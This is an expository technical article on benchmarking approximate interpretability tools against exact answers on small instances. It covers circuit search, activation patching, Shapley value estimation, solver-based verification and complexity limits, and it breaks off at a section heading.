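# Exact solutions on small instances as benchmarks for approximate interpretability tools

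## What these tools compute and what counts as an exact answer

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as the words of a prompt or the pixels of an image, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Researchers call the numbers that appear inside the network for a given input activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can record all of them, but there are far too many to read. Interpretability tools reduce them to something a person can understand, such as a ranking of the words in the prompt by importance or a short list of the internal parts responsible for the output.

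Most of these tools estimate a quantity that has an exact definition but would take too long to compute on a large model. The exact answer is the true value, or the true optimum, of a stated objective, computed without sampling or approximation. A heuristic is a fast method for finding that answer, without a guarantee of success. A small instance is a model or input small enough for researchers to compute the exact answer. They can then run the fast tool on the same instance and measure how far its result is from the exact answer.

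A component is any part of the network that a researcher treats as one unit. In language models the usual choices are single neurons, attention heads (units that move information from earlier words to later ones) and the connections between such parts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes the choice as still under debate. A circuit is a subset of the components that is thought to produce a given behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as faithful if the model behaves the same way on a task after a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Ablating a component means replacing its real activations with zeros, averages or values from another input.

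### The quantity behind each tool

People bring four kinds of question to a network: which inputs mattered, which internal parts mattered, what information is present at some point inside, and which training examples mattered. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the communities studying inputs, components and training data worked largely in isolation and still ended up with much the same techniques. Many of their methods either change something and measure the effect on the output, or use a gradient to predict the effect without making the change. (A gradient is the rate at which the output moves when one number moves slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every number at once, which is why these methods are cheap.)

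The simplest exact measure of an input feature's importance is the change in the output when that feature, such as a word or a patch of pixels, is removed. This takes one rerun per feature, but it gives odd results when features work together. Suppose a model answers "yes" only if two particular words are both present. Removing either word eliminates the "yes", so each word gets full credit and the credits add up to twice the output. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added, and it gives each word half the credit. That average covers all 2^*n* subsets of *n* features, so KernelSHAP, the widely used tool, estimates Shapley values from a sample of the subsets.

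For components, the exact quantity is usually the effect measured by activation patching, which runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Each component needs its own rerun. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. This estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, so it can be wrong when the output doesn't. Suppose the output is the square of one activation, and a patch raises that activation from 1 to 3. The output rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The gradient at the starting point is 2 and the activation changes by 2, so attribution patching estimates a change of 4.

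To find out what information a model's activations contain, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a variable from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. They use the probe's measured accuracy as a proxy for the best accuracy any predictor could achieve from those activations. That best accuracy normally can't be computed because it depends on the full distribution of inputs, not only on the sample.

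To measure a training example's effect exactly, one deletes the example, retrains the model and compares the result with the original. Influence functions, which statisticians first developed for linear regression, estimate this effect from gradients and second derivatives without retraining. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have applied gradient methods of this family to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Retraining such a model once for every document in its training set is impractical, and computing exact Shapley values would require retraining it once for every subset of documents.

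### How quickly exhaustive search becomes impossible

Finding the best circuit is the clearest case of an exact answer that becomes infeasible to compute as the number of components grows. Each component is either in the circuit or out of it, so adding one doubles the number of possible circuits. With 20 components there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, and a computer can test them all. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still study, has 144 attention heads, which gives 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, possible circuits. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 7 × 10^26 years. Some algorithms are faster than testing every circuit, but complexity theory puts limits on how much they can help.

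So researchers search heuristically, and the more careful papers state the limits of their results. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes the result of its greedy search as a sparse circuit that suffices for the task, and does not claim that it is the smallest or the only one. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) calls every circuit size it reports an upper bound, and its search converged on 96 percent of predictions for some models and 44 percent for others. The true minimum is no larger than a size reported this way, and an exact benchmark can show how much smaller it is, if at all.

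### Four sources of a reference answer

**Full enumeration.** The most direct way to get an exact answer is to try every case. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues did this for the 14 most influential heads of GPT-2 small, which have 16,384 subsets. Their task was indirect object identification, in which the model has to finish a sentence like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the book to" with the right name, here Anna. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had already worked out a circuit of heads for this task in the same model by hand, though without a complete understanding of every part. For each subset and each of 2,048 pairs of prompts, about 34 million combinations in all, He, Wu and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs at the last word with their outputs on the other prompt of the pair, and checked whether the model switched to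 the other prompt's answer. The smallest subset that worked on more than 90 percent of the pairs had three heads.

The result is exact for those 2,048 pairs and that 90 percent threshold. The exact answer may change with different prompts, thresholds or replacement values. When He and colleagues instead estimated success rates from 100 sampled prompts, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38 percent of the time.

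**A certified optimum.** Proving that no better candidate exists sometimes takes far less computation than checking every candidate. The 14 heads above were selected from the model's 144, so a smaller sufficient set could have included some of the other 130. He and colleagues ruled this out by showing that no single head or pair of heads anywhere in the model suffices. This took 144 checks for single heads and 10,296 for pairs, or 10,440 in total, compared with about 2 × 10^43 possible subsets. The approach is practical here because the smallest set has only three heads. If it had 20, the same approach would have to rule out more than 10^23 sets of 19. Optimization solvers can handle larger problems by proving that whole groups of candidates cannot contain the optimum and discarding each group in one step.

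A weaker property, that no single node can be deleted, is easy to mistake for a certificate of this kind. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows the difference with a toy network. The network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and six nodes whose values it combines with XOR (which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1). Node 1 carries *x*₂, nodes 2 and 3 both carry *x*₁, nodes 4 and 5 both carry *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and node 6 always carries 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs *x*₂, and node 1 alone is a faithful circuit. A standard greedy search starts from all six nodes and deletes one at a time as long as the output stays correct. It can delete node 6, but every further deletion would break a cancelling pair or remove node 1, so it stops with five nodes, five times as many as necessary. Listing all 64 subsets of the nodes exposes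 the problem, because the 16 faithful ones include node 1 alone.

For some models, a formula that exploits the model's structure gives the exact answer without listing all 2^*n* subsets of features. A linear model, for example, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If "absent" means that a feature takes some baseline value, adding the feature changes the output by its weight times its difference from the baseline, whatever other features are present. This contribution is the same in every order, so it equals the average over all orders. Decision trees allow a similar but more complicated shortcut. These formulas work even on large inputs, but only for models with the right structure.

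The remaining option is to build the mechanism into the network. Researchers can compile or train a network to carry out an algorithm they have specified, which gives them a known-mechanism model, and then test whether a tool finds the mechanism. This scales better than enumeration because the designer knows where the intended algorithm sits in a network of any size. Researchers still have to check separately whether the intended circuit is the smallest faithful one, or the only one.

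Some recent results fall just short of these categories. He and colleagues also studied seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks each, and in 6 of the 16 model-task combinations they narrowed the size of the smallest sufficient set of heads to a single number. They tested on randomly drawn prompts until the chance of a false claim fell below a preset level. This gives a statistical guarantee rather than a strictly exact answer, but it works on models far too large for enumeration.

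### The operations research precedent

The practice of scoring heuristics against optimal solutions comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and scheduling. Its standard test case is the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Lin and Kernighan (1973), in *An Effective Heuristic Algorithm for the Traveling-Salesman Problem*, reported that their method produced optimum solutions for every problem they tried, up to 110 cities. Exact solvers also kept improving. Johnson and McGeoch (1997), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, reported that by 1994 the largest nontrivial instance with a certified optimum had 7,397 cities and had taken three to four years of computer time.

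When no optimum was available, researchers compared solutions with other reference values. Slides from NISS, the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences, list options including the ratio to the best solution found so far and the ratio to a computable bound. For the travelling salesman problem, the usual choice is the Held-Karp bound, which no tour can be shorter than and which is typically less than one percent below the true optimum.

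Operations researchers were also early to criticize the practice. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) compared most experiments on heuristics to track meets, because they show which algorithm wins but not why. Hooker also described how benchmark collections become biased. Problems tend to enter the literature in papers that announce a successful new algorithm, so the standard collection fills up with problems that existing algorithms handle well, and new algorithms with different strengths look bad on it. Hooker proposed controlled experiments instead, in which the experimenter generates the problems and varies one characteristic at a time. Small networks suit such experiments because a researcher can train as many as needed and decide how they differ.

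### How to score a heuristic

When the exact answer is a number, the natural score is the relative error, which is the distance between the estimate and the exact value divided by the size of the exact value. When the exact value is close to zero, as it is for the effects of many features and components, the relative error can be large even if the estimate is close.

Often the order matters more than the values. A rank correlation is 1 if the tool puts the items in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. If three heads have exact effects of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and a tool gives 9, 5 and 1, the rank correlation is 1 even though every relative error is 900 percent. This tool is useful for choosing which head to study next, but not for adding up effects.

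When the answer is a set of components, such as a circuit, two common scores measure its overlap with the reference. Precision is the share of returned components that are in the reference, and recall is the share of reference components that the tool returned. When the goal is the smallest circuit, researchers can also count how many more components the tool's circuit has than the optimum, regardless of which ones it picked.

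Suppose the smallest faithful circuit has four components and a heuristic returns a faithful circuit with five. The optimality gap, the difference between the heuristic's result and the exact optimum of the same objective, is one component, or 25 percent. If the five components include the optimal four, recall is 100 percent and precision is 80 percent.

This percentage can be distorted, usually unintentionally. Rardin and Uzsoy (2001), in *Experimental Evaluation of Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*, warn that adding a constant to both results shrinks the measured error even though the difference between them stays the same. If a researcher also counts 20 components that every candidate circuit must contain, a comparison of 5 against 4 becomes 25 against 24, and the gap drops from 25 percent to about 4 percent. Their rule of thumb is to use the ratio that shows the largest error.

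Overlap scores have a worse problem, which is that they can give a correct answer a low score. Suppose two smallest faithful circuits have 4 components each and share one. If a heuristic returns one circuit and the benchmark uses the other as its reference, precision and recall are both 25 percent. Intersection over union (the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components across both circuits) is 1/7, or about 14 percent. The heuristic gets these scores even though its circuit is faithful and no faithful circuit is smaller.

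Such ties do occur. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) enumerated the circuits of a small XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, and found 85 that reproduce its behaviour without error. These circuits vary in size, but preferring the sparsest did not single out one explanation either. The safe procedure is to score a returned circuit on the objective, meaning its size and faithfulness, and to use overlap only after checking how many optima there are. Full enumeration gives that count, but a certified optimum generally does not, because a proof that no circuit has fewer than 4 components does not show how many have exactly 4. He and colleagues found exactly one sufficient pair of heads in each of five retrained versions of GPT-2 small, so an overlap score would be fair in those cases.

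### Three separate ways to fail

A tool has an optimality gap when its search fails to find a better answer to the stated objective. Small exact benchmarks measure this gap directly, which is what they do best.

Objective mismatch occurs when a tool finds the exact optimum of an objective that does not match what its user wants to know. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes attribution, which splits a single prediction into contributions from each feature, from the causal question of how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. A loan applicant who wants to know what a higher income would do is asking the causal question, and in real life a higher income tends to change other entries on the form as well. An exact Shapley value may not answer that question. Circuit discovery can have a similar problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability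 of Language Models* explains that the usual workflow averages scores over all the examples of a task and returns one circuit, which assumes that the model handles all of those examples the same way. If the model uses two different mechanisms, the best single circuit combines them, and a better search will not separate them.

Scoring a tool against the exact optimum cannot reveal a mismatch between the objective and a good explanation, because a tool that finds the optimum of the wrong objective scores perfectly. Exact answers still help diagnose the problem, since a true optimum that is a poor explanation shows that the objective has to change, not the search. When a model was built with a known mechanism, researchers can also compare the optimum with that mechanism.

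The remaining failure concerns transfer, that is, whether accuracy measured on small instances holds on large models. Rardin and Uzsoy call exact solution of small instances their least favourite way of evaluating most heuristics for this reason. A search method can cover a large fraction of a small problem's solutions and look better than it is. A method that builds its answer in one pass can look worse than it is, because one or two wrong choices weigh heavily when there are few choices to make. Johnson and McGeoch's measurements show how this plays out. The figures are average percentages above the Held-Karp bound, for four simple heuristics on cities scattered at random in a square:

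| Heuristic | 100 cities | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke-Wright | 9.2 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| Christofides | 9.5 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Greedy | 19.5 | 17.0 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 25.6 | 26.0 | 24.3 | 23.6 |

At 100 cities Clarke-Wright is narrowly the best of the four heuristics, but from 1,000 cities on it trails Christofides. Greedy improves steadily with size. Most of the ranking still holds after a thousandfold increase in size, so the small instances were useful here. Changing the type of problem altered the ranking much more. When Johnson and McGeoch drew the distances between cities independently at random, Clarke-Wright went from 270 percent above the bound at 100 cities to 5,620 percent at about 32,000, and finished behind both greedy and nearest neighbour at every size. A change in the type of problem is probably the bigger worry for interpretability,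 because a frontier language model differs from a toy network in what it has learned as well as in size.

A benchmark made only of small instances cannot detect when results fail to carry over to larger ones. Johnson and McGeoch could see the rankings change because they could compare results with the Held-Karp bound at every size, up to a million cities. The equivalent for circuits would be an easily computed lower limit on the size of the smallest faithful circuit in a large model. For sufficient sets of heads, He and colleagues have begun to establish such limits by ruling out every single head and every pair in models with billions of parameters. Testing the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model, and the results show only that a sufficient set must have at least three heads.

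## How exact answers are computed and where the cost becomes too high

An exact method has to find the best answer and prove that no better one exists. Enumeration does both by checking every candidate. Other exact methods use structure in the problem to skip most of the checks, so they only work where that structure is present.

### Enumeration

Enumeration tests every candidate and returns those that pass. The total time is the number of candidates times the time per test, and a single test can take long. If a circuit has to match the model on every possible input, rather than on a fixed set of prompts, each test has to run through all the inputs. A network with 20 components and 20 binary inputs has 2^20 candidate circuits and 2^20 inputs, which makes about 1.1 trillion runs. At a million runs per second this takes 13 days, and adding one component and one input quadruples the time. Recent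 enumerations have therefore stayed small. Méloux and colleagues used six hidden neurons, and He and colleagues used 14 attention heads.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound builds candidates step by step and keeps track of the best complete one so far. For each partial candidate, it calculates a lower bound on the objective value of its completions. If that bound is no lower than the value of the best complete candidate, the algorithm discards all those completions at once.

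One example is the rule list, a simple classifier that applies if-then rules in order and predicts using the first one that matches. Suppose a bank has records of 40 borrowers who defaulted and many more who repaid. Each rule has the form "if the borrower has this property, predict default", and the list predicts repayment for everyone else. A list's score is its number of errors plus 5 for each rule, and lower is better.

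Property A applies to 24 of the 40 defaulters. Property B applies to 20 and property C to the other 20, and A shares 12 defaulters with each. None of the three applies to anyone who repaid. A greedy method starts with A, which removes the most errors, and then needs both B and C to cover the remaining 16 defaulters. Its list has three rules and no errors, which gives an objective value of 15. A list with just B and C also makes no errors and has an objective value of 10, so the greedy list has an optimality gap of 5, or 50 percent.

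Now add 97 more properties, each of which applies to at least 6 borrowers who repaid. There are about 9 billion possible lists of exactly five rules, but branch and bound can discard all of them once it has found the list with B and C, which has an objective value of 10. Each rule adds 5, so any list with two or more rules scores at least 10. Any list that begins with one of the 97 new properties scores at least 11, because later rules cannot undo the first rule's 6 or more errors. The only other lists are the empty list, which scores 40, and the one-rule lists for A, B and C, which score 21, 25 and 25, so 10 is the proven minimum.

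CORELS, a program that Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses bounds like these and found certified optimal rule lists for some real data sets in seconds. If a user stops a branch-and-bound search early, the search can still report the best candidate so far and a lower bound on the optimum, which together limit the optimality gap.

The difficulty with neural networks is finding a good bound, because a set of components can fail even when a smaller set inside it works. In the six-node XOR network from Hadad and colleagues, node 1 alone gives the right output, but nodes 1 and 2 together do not. An algorithm that discarded all subsets of nodes 1 and 2 after that pair failed would miss the optimum.

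### Logic solvers and neural network verifiers

Another approach is to write the network as a set of constraints and use a general-purpose solver to search for a counterexample, such as an input in a given range on which a circuit and the full model disagree. The solver finds a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

Satisfiability (SAT) solvers take clauses such as "*a* or not *b*" and search for true-or-false values of the variables that make every clause true. Most modern ones use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver assigns some values, works out the consequences, and, when it reaches a contradiction, adds a clause that rules out the combination responsible. SAT solvers suit networks with binary activations. Encoding an ordinary network takes many more variables because every number has to be represented in bits.

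Integer programming, which handles linear constraints on both whole and real numbers, is often a better fit. Many networks use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU is linear once the sign of its input is fixed, so the encoding needs one 0-or-1 variable per neuron to record that sign.

Suppose a network has one input *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs ReLU(2*x* − 1) − ReLU(*x*), where an output above 0 counts as a "yes". Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so a quick estimate puts the output between −1 and 1, which doesn't show whether it can exceed 0. Splitting on the first neuron gives the exact answer. If *x* is below 0.5, the first term is 0 and the output is −*x*. If *x* is 0.5 or more, the output is (2*x* − 1) − *x*, or *x* − 1. Neither can be above 0, so the output is never a "yes". The second neuron needs no split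 because *x* is never negative.

Neural network verifiers are programs that use this kind of reasoning. Many of them use branch and bound, splitting on neurons whose state is undecided and using range estimates to close branches early. With 50 undecided neurons there are up to 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. Running time therefore depends more on the number of undecided neurons than on the number of parameters, and fewer neurons are undecided when the question covers a smaller range of inputs. In 2022 the annual verifier competition VNN-COMP included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the questions about it allowed only small changes to an image. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to encode because attention multiplies activations, and splitting on ReLUs does not make those products linear. Hadad and colleagues' 2026 work on certified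 circuits used image classifiers.

A verifier's proof covers every input in the range, which sampling cannot do. The proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers. A verifier also checks only one proposed circuit or feature set at a time. To find the smallest one that passes, a researcher has to run a second search over the candidates and call the verifier on each one it tries.

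### Shortcuts for special models

Exact answers are much easier to compute for decision trees. Suppose a tree takes 30 yes-or-no features and has three leaves that predict "yes", reached after 2, 3 and 5 questions, with no feature repeated along a path. Every input ends at exactly one leaf, and each question halves the number of inputs that remain. The three leaves therefore cover 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of all inputs, so the tree predicts "yes" for 13/32 of them, or 436,207,616 out of about a billion. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for trees with a more elaborate version of this counting. Its computation time depends on the size of the tree, not the number of possible inputs, so it remains practical for trees with hundreds of features.

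Linear models have shortcuts too, but for different questions. Suppose a model has weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, all four features are present, and it outputs "yes" when the total is at least 6. Fixing the features with the largest weights first finds the smallest set that guarantees the "yes". The first feature guarantees a total of only 5, but the first two guarantee 8, so the smallest set has two features. This works because each missing feature lowers the total by a fixed amount, regardless of the other features.

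### Complexity classes and explanations of inputs

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input size, such as *n*^3. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe P and NP are different, in which case no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem.

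Some problems fall outside NP. For problems in coNP, a computer can quickly check a counterexample that proves the answer is "no". Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works for every case?", where even checking one choice may be a coNP problem. Problems that ask how many solutions there are belong to #P, and the hardest of them are #P-complete.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses these classes to compare how hard it is to explain the predictions of three types of classifier with yes-or-no features. The three types are free binary decision diagrams, which generalize decision trees; perceptrons, which are linear models with a threshold; and multilayer perceptrons, which are basic neural networks with ReLUs.

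| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* features flip the prediction? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Does this set of features fix the prediction? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Do some *k* features fix the prediction? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions of a partial input get a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

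Exact answers are never easier to compute for neural networks than for decision diagrams or perceptrons. Counting is easy for decision diagrams and hard for perceptrons, but the reverse is true for finding the smallest sufficient feature set. So whether a type of model can supply exact answers for a benchmark depends on the question.

### The complexity of finding circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyzed the internal components of multilayer perceptrons in the same way, treating each neuron as a component. They defined a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that reproduces the model's output on its own. They distinguished local questions, about known inputs, from global ones, about every possible input.

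| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most *k* neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most *k* neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most *k* neurons transfer another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any *k* neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
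| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Because SAT is NP-complete, researchers can efficiently translate the local questions in the first three rows into SAT and use an existing solver. Adolfi and colleagues show that the global sufficient-circuit problem is in a higher class, so under standard assumptions it has no such translation. They suggest that this helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail on other inputs.

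A hard problem may still be manageable if the running time grows rapidly only with some small quantity. Suppose the running time is 2^*k* × *n*, where *n* is the number of neurons and *k* is another quantity, called a parameter. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, that is about a million steps, whereas *n*^*k* would be 10^30. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if an algorithm can confine the rapid growth to the parameter in this way. The fourth question in the table is an example, because a given set of 10 neurons has only 1,024 subsets to test, however large the rest of the network is.

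W[1]-hardness is the counterpart of NP-hardness for parameterized problems. A W[1]-hard problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm unless FPT and W[1] are the same class. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard for parameters that include the network's depth, its largest weight and the circuit's size, so shallow networks are no easier in general. They also show that finding a smallest sufficient feature set is already NP-hard with one hidden layer, although Barceló and colleagues had found some explanation questions about inputs to be easier for shallow networks than for deep ones.

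Approximate answers can also be hard to compute. For the smallest sufficient circuit, Adolfi and colleagues rule out polynomial-time algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum, and approximation schemes that get as close as the user likes in exchange for more computing time. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm, including one that gives the right answer with high probability. Ruling out arbitrarily close approximation does not rule out an algorithm that is always within, say, a factor of two of the optimum.

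Weaker questions can be easy to answer. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal is known to change the output. A simple way to find one for a given input is to delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. With 1,000 neurons this takes at most 1,000 runs, or about 10 with a binary search over the deletion order. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful.

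ACDC, a circuit discovery algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, also tries deleting components one at a time and keeps each deletion if its effect is small. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but, because it runs in polynomial time, is unlikely to solve the harder problem of finding minimal ones.

### What worst-case hardness means for trained networks

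All of these results concern the worst case. If P and NP are different, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard circuit problem fails on some networks, but training may never produce such networks. Hardness proofs typically construct a network whose weights encode some other hard problem, and a network trained to complete sentences may be very different. The theorems also describe how running time grows with network size, so they don't rule out finding an exact answer for any particular network.

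Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They cite experiments in which circuit discovery methods disagreed with one another or returned unfaithful circuits. This evidence is fairly indirect, because two methods can also disagree when they use different kinds of ablation or when several circuits are equally good, as in the XOR network with 85 perfect circuits. The proof by He and colleagues that no single head or pair of heads is sufficient in GPT-2 small is an easy case. But it covers one task and a few large components, and the same question about thousands of neurons could be much harder.

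As a result, no fast method will come with a guarantee for all networks, so researchers have to measure accuracy on the networks they care about. A polynomial-time method can also be too slow. One rerun per neuron is efficient by the standards of complexity theory, but it takes too much compute for a model with millions of neurons and a large set of prompts.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

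NP-hardness leaves a wide range of running times open. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^√*n* steps is far faster than one that takes 2^*n*, but it still isn't polynomial. To be more precise, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant *c* above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT (SAT with at most three variables per clause) needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables.

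The hypothesis is false. OpenAI released a faster algorithm with a computer-checked proof on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with an independent refutation. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm without human input. Lance Fortnow gives the new exponent as roughly *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*) in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, but the running time is still far from polynomial. P versus NP remains open, and every NP-hardness result above stands, since none relied on ETH.

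Practical solvers have not become faster either. If one ignores constant factors and uses base-2 logarithms, the new exponent at *n* = 2^100 is still about 0.66*n*. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's parameter choices that the faster of its algorithm's two versions does nothing cleverer than exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL.

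Even in theory, a faster 3-SAT algorithm does not automatically speed up other problems. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling-salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a circuit question into SAT also adds variables, because the encoding must represent the network's arithmetic as well as the choice of neurons. The algorithm may therefore be no faster than trying all subsets of neurons.

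The conclusions of theorems that assumed ETH may still be true, but they now need another justification. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990 and is consistent with the new algorithms. It rules out a running time of 2^(*L*^0.99) for formulas of length *L*, or of 2^(*L*^*c*) for any other fixed *c* below 1. They show that many ETH-based lower bounds survive with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, if a proof turns 3-SAT formulas of size *s* into networks whose descriptions have size *s*², ETH would have ruled out algorithms much faster than 2^√*L* for networks of description length *L*. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(*L*^0.49). In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch suggests an even weaker replacement, that 3-SAT requires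 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for some *c* between 0 and 1.

The W[1]-hardness proofs are unaffected, but they show that a problem is hard only if FPT and W[1] differ, an assumption that ETH used to support. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that a version of ETH is equivalent to the claim that FPT differs from M[1], a class contained in W[1], so that claim fails along with ETH. W[1] may still be larger than FPT, and by assuming that it is, Molter recovers many of the old lower bounds and proves seven new ones.

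The assumption that FPT and W[1] differ, however, gives a less precise limit than ETH did. ETH implied that no algorithm for finding a group of *k* mutually connected points in a network of *n* points could do much better than *n*^*k* steps. The FPT and W[1] assumption rules out a fixed power of *n* for all *k*, but it would allow *n*^√*k*. With 1,000 points and *k* = 9, *n*^*k* is 10^27 steps and *n*^√*k* is 10^9. Molter reports that a new hypothesis from Szeider, about finding such groups in a square grid, would restore the stronger limit.

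## Shapley values: sampled estimates against exact ones

Exact Shapley values are practical to compute only for short inputs and for models with a suitable structure, such as decision trees. Researchers use these cases to measure the error of the usual sampling tools. The error depends heavily on how many features interact at once, which makes Shapley values harder to estimate for neural networks than for the tree models in most benchmarks.

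### The formula and its cost

Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present. The rule that defines *v* is called the value function. It might, for example, set every absent feature to a fixed baseline value. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

The sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out feature *i*, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets with the same size as *S*. The formula averages the feature's contribution within each set size and then averages over the sizes. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule has all four of these properties: the credits add up to the total change in output, interchangeable features get equal credit, a feature that never changes the output gets none, and each feature's credit in the sum of two games is the sum of its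 credits in the two games.

Suppose the output is 1 if feature 1 is present together with feature 2 or feature 3, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 adds nothing to the empty set, but it adds 1 to {2}, {3} and {2, 3}. The weights of those three sets are 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Feature 2 adds 1 only when feature 1 is present and feature 3 is absent, so its value is 1/6, and feature 3 also gets 1/6. Removing features 1, 2 and 3 one at a time from the full input instead lowers the output by 1, 0 and 0, because feature 1 with either of the other two is enough for an output of 1.

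Computing *v* for all 2^*n* subsets takes 16,384 model runs for 14 features and about 1.3 × 10^30 for 100.

### How the sampling tools work

Permutation sampling adds the features one at a time in a random order and credits each with the resulting change in output. It repeats this with new orders and averages each feature's credits. In the example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives credits of 0, 1 and 0, and averaging over all six orders gives the exact Shapley values.

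KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values by regression. It gives each feature a score and predicts the output for a subset by adding up the scores of its features. Among scores that add up to the total change in output, the exact Shapley values minimize the weighted squared error over all subsets. A subset of size *s* has weight 1/[C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*)]. With three features, all the weights are equal. If feature 1 gets a score of *a* and the other two share the rest, the squared errors in the example add up to *a*² + 2(1 − *a*)², which is lowest at *a* = 2/3. KernelSHAP solves this regression on a sample of subsets, most of which are very small or very large.

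Because the sample is random, a second run can give different values and even a different ranking of the features. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, reduced this variation using a simpler model whose exact Shapley values they could calculate. They estimated the values of both models from the same subsets, measured the error on the simpler one, and used that error to correct the estimate for the original. This cut the variance by up to 90 percent.

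Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that nearly all of KernelSHAP's error on a census data set was random variation, not bias. They also proposed paired sampling, in which the tool runs the model on each sampled subset of features and on the set of all the other features. However, their reference values were very good estimates from long sampling runs, not exact answers.

### Exact values for a hundred features

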